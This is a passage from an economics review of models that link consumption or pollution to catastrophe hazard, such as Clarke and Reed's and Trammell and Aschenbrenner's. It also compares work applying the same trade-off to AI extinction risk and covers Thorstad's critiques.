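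Narain and Fisher say their results change little if utility after the catastrophe depends on the stocks of pollution and equipment. This does not answer de Zeeuw and Zemel, because Narain and Fisher study how sunk capital and slow decay change the best policy in a world that already faces the risk, and do not compare that world with a safe one.

### Disasters that strike more than once

*Escaping Damocles' Sword* (Brausmann and Bretschger, 2024) models a growing economy hit by repeated disasters, such as floods, storms and droughts. Each disaster destroys a share of the economy's capital, which includes skills as well as buildings, and that share rises with the stock of greenhouse gases. Society divides its output between consumption, new capital and abatement.

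In this setting, more frequent disasters justify spending a larger share of output on abatement, even if pollution has no effect on how often they strike. Cutting pollution makes the next disaster smaller, even though it can't prevent it. Pollution also remains after each disaster and makes later ones worse. If pollution does make disasters more frequent, and they strike at least as often as when their frequency is fixed, the best share to spend on abatement is larger than in the fixed case and growth is slower.

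The size of the effect depends heavily on people's risk aversion. Brausmann and Bretschger raise the yearly chance of a severe disaster, one that costs roughly 5 to 10 percent of world output, from 0.4 to 2 percent. With fairly strong risk aversion and cheap abatement, optimal abatement spending rises from just under 1 percent of output to 2.9 percent. Optimal spending hardly changes with logarithmic utility, a common choice because it simplifies the mathematics. They conclude that logarithmic utility is harmless only when disasters are mild.

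### When collapse ends all later choice

Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, review this field and find that the best response depends strongly on the characteristics of the threat. The original assumption, that collapse ends all later choice, can therefore still suit some threats. In that case, nobody remains to suffer from inherited pollution or benefit from its absence, so the user cost after collapse, m₂, is exactly zero. Adding de Zeeuw and Zemel's extra term would charge today's polluters for harm that nobody will experience.

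Polasky and colleagues compare the discounting effect to the effect of an individual's risk of death. This comparison supports Clarke and Reed if collapse kills the whole society. It is less convincing if the society survives in misery, which is the more natural reading of a U0 far below zero. A constant U0 would then mean that the survivors are so badly off that cleaner air or water would make no difference to them. This difficulty does not arise if a planner uses a very low U0 to represent how bad it would be for society to end.

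The assumption can also be nearly right when some people survive. Suppose a collapse left a tenth of the population alive and old pollution hurt each survivor as much as it would have without the collapse. If the planner adds up utility across people, m₂ would be about a tenth of m₀. The right side of the test would then be about 90 percent of its value in Clarke and Reed's model, and a constant risk would still favour more pollution.

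## How does the model relate to work on existential risk and growth?

Since 2019, several economists have asked how economic growth affects the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their models resemble Clarke and Reed's in that a planner chooses how much people consume, consumption raises a hazard rate, and a catastrophe ends all later choice. The resemblance seems to come from shared methods, because nothing in these papers suggests that they drew on Clarke and Reed.

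### Citations and ancestry

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites neither Clarke and Reed nor Tsur and Zemel. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which applies similar equations to artificial intelligence, does not cite Clarke and Reed either. RePEc, an online index of economics papers, does not list Clarke and Reed among the references for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

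*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), an early draft from the same project, credits other work, by Nancy Stokey and by Robert Hall and Charles Jones. Stokey showed in 1998 that pollution can rise and then fall as an economy develops. In her model, pollution makes people worse off but does not threaten their survival. Hall and Jones showed in 2007 that as people grow richer, extra days of life become more valuable relative to extra consumption. Aschenbrenner combined the two ideas by letting consumption endanger everyone at once.

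Clarke and Reed's model could have influenced Trammell and Aschenbrenner without being cited. Trammell and Aschenbrenner thank Rick van der Ploeg, whose work on carbon taxes uses the same kind of hazard rate, for his comments, but this is weak evidence of influence. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that both models treat the survival probability as a quantity to track over time, which leads to much the same equations. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the shadow price of survival is the expected value of civilisation, which is the same as Clarke and Reed's L if utility after a collapse is zero.

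Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?* (1995), by Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon, the earlier paper closest to their own. They say that Baranzini and Bourguignon found conditions under which the growth path with the highest expected discounted utility also has the lowest chance of existential catastrophe. Under those conditions, even an impatient planner would do everything possible to protect humanity's future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the two goals never coincide perfectly in their own model. The goals also don't coincide in the worked example of Clarke and Reed's model, where the safest pollution stock is zero, which would require people to consume nothing, while the best stock is 5.8 when U0 is −4.

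### Careful societies still collapse

At a stock of 5.8, the hazard is about 0.0034 a year, which gives the society a 71 percent chance of surviving for a century and about a 3 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years. If it had ignored the risk and kept its stock at 10, those chances would have been 37 percent and about 1 in 22,000. Caution lets the society expect to last much longer, but its probability of survival still tends to zero over time, as it does under any constant positive hazard.

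The planner accepts this because it discounts future utility. At 2 percent a year, utility a thousand years away gets about two billionths of the weight of utility today, so losing it barely reduces the total the planner is maximizing.

A society has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the total over all time to be finite. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, it halves whenever the elapsed time doubles, so the total hazard is the same between years 100 and 200, between years 200 and 400, and between years 400 and 800. The total therefore grows without limit, and collapse is certain even though each year is safer than the last. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t² has a finite total.

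Clarke and Reed's assumptions allow a safe range of low pollution in which the hazard is zero. But if the hazard rises smoothly from zero at the edge of that range, the best steady state lies at least slightly beyond the edge, unless the steady state the planner would choose in the absence of risk is already within the range. This is because a little more pollution at the edge adds almost nothing to the risk, so the planner treats the added risk as negligible. A lower U0 moves the best stock closer to the edge but never onto it.

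### Emissions that end at a finite date

In their work on endogenous discounting, Tsur and Zemel reach a different conclusion for climate change in a growing economy. They find that society should stop emitting greenhouse gases at a finite date, so that the hazard vanishes in the long run.

In the worked example, if all new pollution stopped when the stock was 5.8, the stock would decay at 8 percent a year. The hazard depends on the square of the stock, so it would decay at 16 percent a year from its starting value of 0.0034. The total future hazard would be 0.0034/0.16, or about 0.02, and the environment would have a 98 percent chance of lasting for ever. But stopping pollution in that example also means stopping consumption, so Tsur and Zemel's advice makes sense only where people can consume without emitting.

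Tsur and Zemel also find that growth strengthens the case for acting on the hazard, presumably because a richer society has more to lose. Growth makes an untaxed market more dangerous as well. The best emission path and the market's path lie at opposite ends of the feasible range, and Tsur and Zemel derive a "hazard tax" that would move the economy from the market's path to the best one.

### What growth adds

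Trammell and Aschenbrenner write consumption as

C = Ax

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of this potential that the planner lets them consume. Lowering x might mean banning a risky production process or paying for a system that detects pandemics. Technology grows at a constant rate g. The hazard rate is

ψ = kA^a x^b

where k is a positive constant, b is greater than a, a is greater than zero, and b is greater than one. If x stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. Substituting C/A for x gives

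ψ = kC^b / A^(b−a)

so if consumption stays the same, better technology makes the world safer. The society can hold its living standards steady and spend all its new capacity on safety.

With technology fixed, this is close to the steady-state hazard in Clarke and Reed's model. In the worked example, a steady pollution stock is 12.5 times consumption, so the hazard is about 0.0156C². Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use an exponent of 2 in their main simulation.

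In their model, however, today's consumption affects only today's risk and leaves behind no ordinary pollution damage that a catastrophe could cancel. There is therefore no future damage to discount, and risk never justifies more consumption than the planner would allow without it. This rules out Clarke and Reed's more surprising result, that a risk of collapse can justify more pollution.

Whether the society can last depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use

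u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

where a higher η (γ in their notation) means that it loses value faster. When η is 1, utility is ln C. Once it is worth giving up some consumption for safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−η) = bψv

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future. The left side is the gain in utility from a small proportional increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the extra risk. Rearranged, the condition gives the best hazard rate as C^(1−η)/(bv).

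If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and so does v. As consumption grows, C^(1−η) shrinks towards zero and the best hazard shrinks with it. When η is 1.5 and v is near its ceiling, a society that consumes four times as much should accept half the hazard. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so its total is finite and the society may last for ever. Catastrophe is certain if η is 1, because the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and also if η is below 1, because the hazard settles at a positive constant.

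The hazard can also rise before it falls. In a poor society, extra consumption is very valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and spends nothing on safety. The hazard then grows with technology. After a certain date, it becomes worthwhile to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution.

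In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, η is 1.5, and the discount rate and the growth rate of technology are both 2 percent. The first year stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The simulated hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Civilisation's chance of never suffering a catastrophe from today onward is about 65 percent in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that spending nothing on safety until the hazard peaks is an unappealing feature of the model, and show that a modified hazard function can remove it.

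Growth has a similar effect in the worked example of Clarke and Reed's model. If better technology doubled the consumption that people get from each unit of pollution, their logarithmic utility would rise by 0.69 at any given pollution stock. This would change the best stock just as lowering U0 by 0.69 would. With U0 at −4, the best stock would fall from 5.8 to about 5.4, even though consumption would rise by about 85 percent. If technology kept improving at a steady rate, the hazard would eventually fall in proportion to 1/t, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when η is 1. The society would keep getting safer, but too slowly to avoid eventual collapse.

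### Is faster growth safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology usually makes long-run survival more likely. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level. It also sooner becomes rich enough to want more safety. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

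Stagnation, by contrast, would be fatal, because it would keep the hazard at a positive level. A steady state in Clarke and Reed's model is this kind of stagnation. Slow growth may not be enough either. With the simulation's parameters, technology that grew in proportion to t^k would allow lasting survival only if k were greater than 5.

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft has a separate safety sector, with its own workers and scientists, and gives a similar result. In this model, thirty years of faster population growth, which speeds up research, raise the chance of long-run survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. But a temporary boom that leaves the economy no larger in the long run lowers that chance by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds to the danger for a while without making people spend heavily on safety any sooner.

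The argument depends on safety keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1+t)², so safety improves over time but not with faster technology. If A equals the square root of 1+t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent, but if A equals (1+t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

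The effect of faster technological development on risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, faster development brings the same risks sooner and leaves the total risk unchanged. If it's more dangerous to run many experiments at once, faster development can raise the total risk. In that case, complete stagnation is the safest path, provided that existing technology is harmless.

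Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine the two kinds of risk and conclude that the growth rate of technology that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate may be finite but is always positive if existing technology poses any risk. This doesn't mean that faster is always safer, because the safest rate could be lower than today's. Finding out whether it is would take evidence about how dangerous existing technologies and new experiments are.

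### Applying the trade-off to artificial intelligence

Charles Jones applied the trade-off to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to *AI acceleration* in Faster, please!, he found that even unlimited wealth may not justify risking extinction if people are strongly averse to risk. They might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer, because the possible gain and the possible loss would then both be years of life.

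Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. In their main case, where the curvature of utility (η) is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, the planner would accept a one-off risk of at most 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit would be about 45 percent. The limits differ so much because utility has a ceiling when η is 1.5, and in their calibration people are already very close to it.

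The 0.28 percent figure should not carry much weight, though. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death, which would make a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. With the same η, Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose parameters that make a year of life worth four times a year's consumption. Using that value in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk to about 21 percent.

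Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises with consumption, the case most like Clarke and Reed's. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in their main case should never accept the AI. But that planner can only accept or refuse, and after an AI takeover nobody spends anything to reduce the growing hazard. Growiec and Prettner expect that if the AI took the hazard into account, the hazard would rise and then fall, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

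### Does consumption cause the gravest risks?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for this idea but objects that it ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much they consume.

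Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this criticism applies to an earlier draft and that their current model withstands it. In the current model, technology raises the hazard directly, even if x never changes. That answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the argument now depends on the assumption that b is greater than a. Under this assumption, a society can always offset the danger of new technology by giving up the extra consumption that the technology allows. If b were no greater than a, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

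Their evidence on b comes from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. The spending is about 0.06 percent of world consumption and would remove at least 5 percent of the risk, which implies that b is now above 86. This suggests that the first safety measures are cheap for what they achieve, but it is only weak evidence on whether safety spending could keep pace with much more dangerous technologies, which is closer to what Thorstad doubts.

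Thorstad also points out that societies may not choose the best policy. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, suggested one reason why: even very rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result.

The objection about consumption has little force against Clarke and Reed's model in its original use, because consumption does create much of the pollution that can poison a river or warm the climate. Nor did they argue that growth would bring safety. The objection does count against applying their equations to engineered pandemics or AI. If P stood for dangerous knowledge instead of pollution, its natural decay would be close to zero, because people seldom forget how to make something once many of them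 know. Consuming less would then slow the rise in the hazard but could not reverse it.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is closer to Clarke and Reed's reasoning. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk. Removing this century's risk entirely is then worth exactly one century of life, whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent, because a higher risk also means a shorter expected future. In Clarke and Reed's model, a background hazard that society cannot avoid lowers L for the same reason, which reduces the reward for polluting less.
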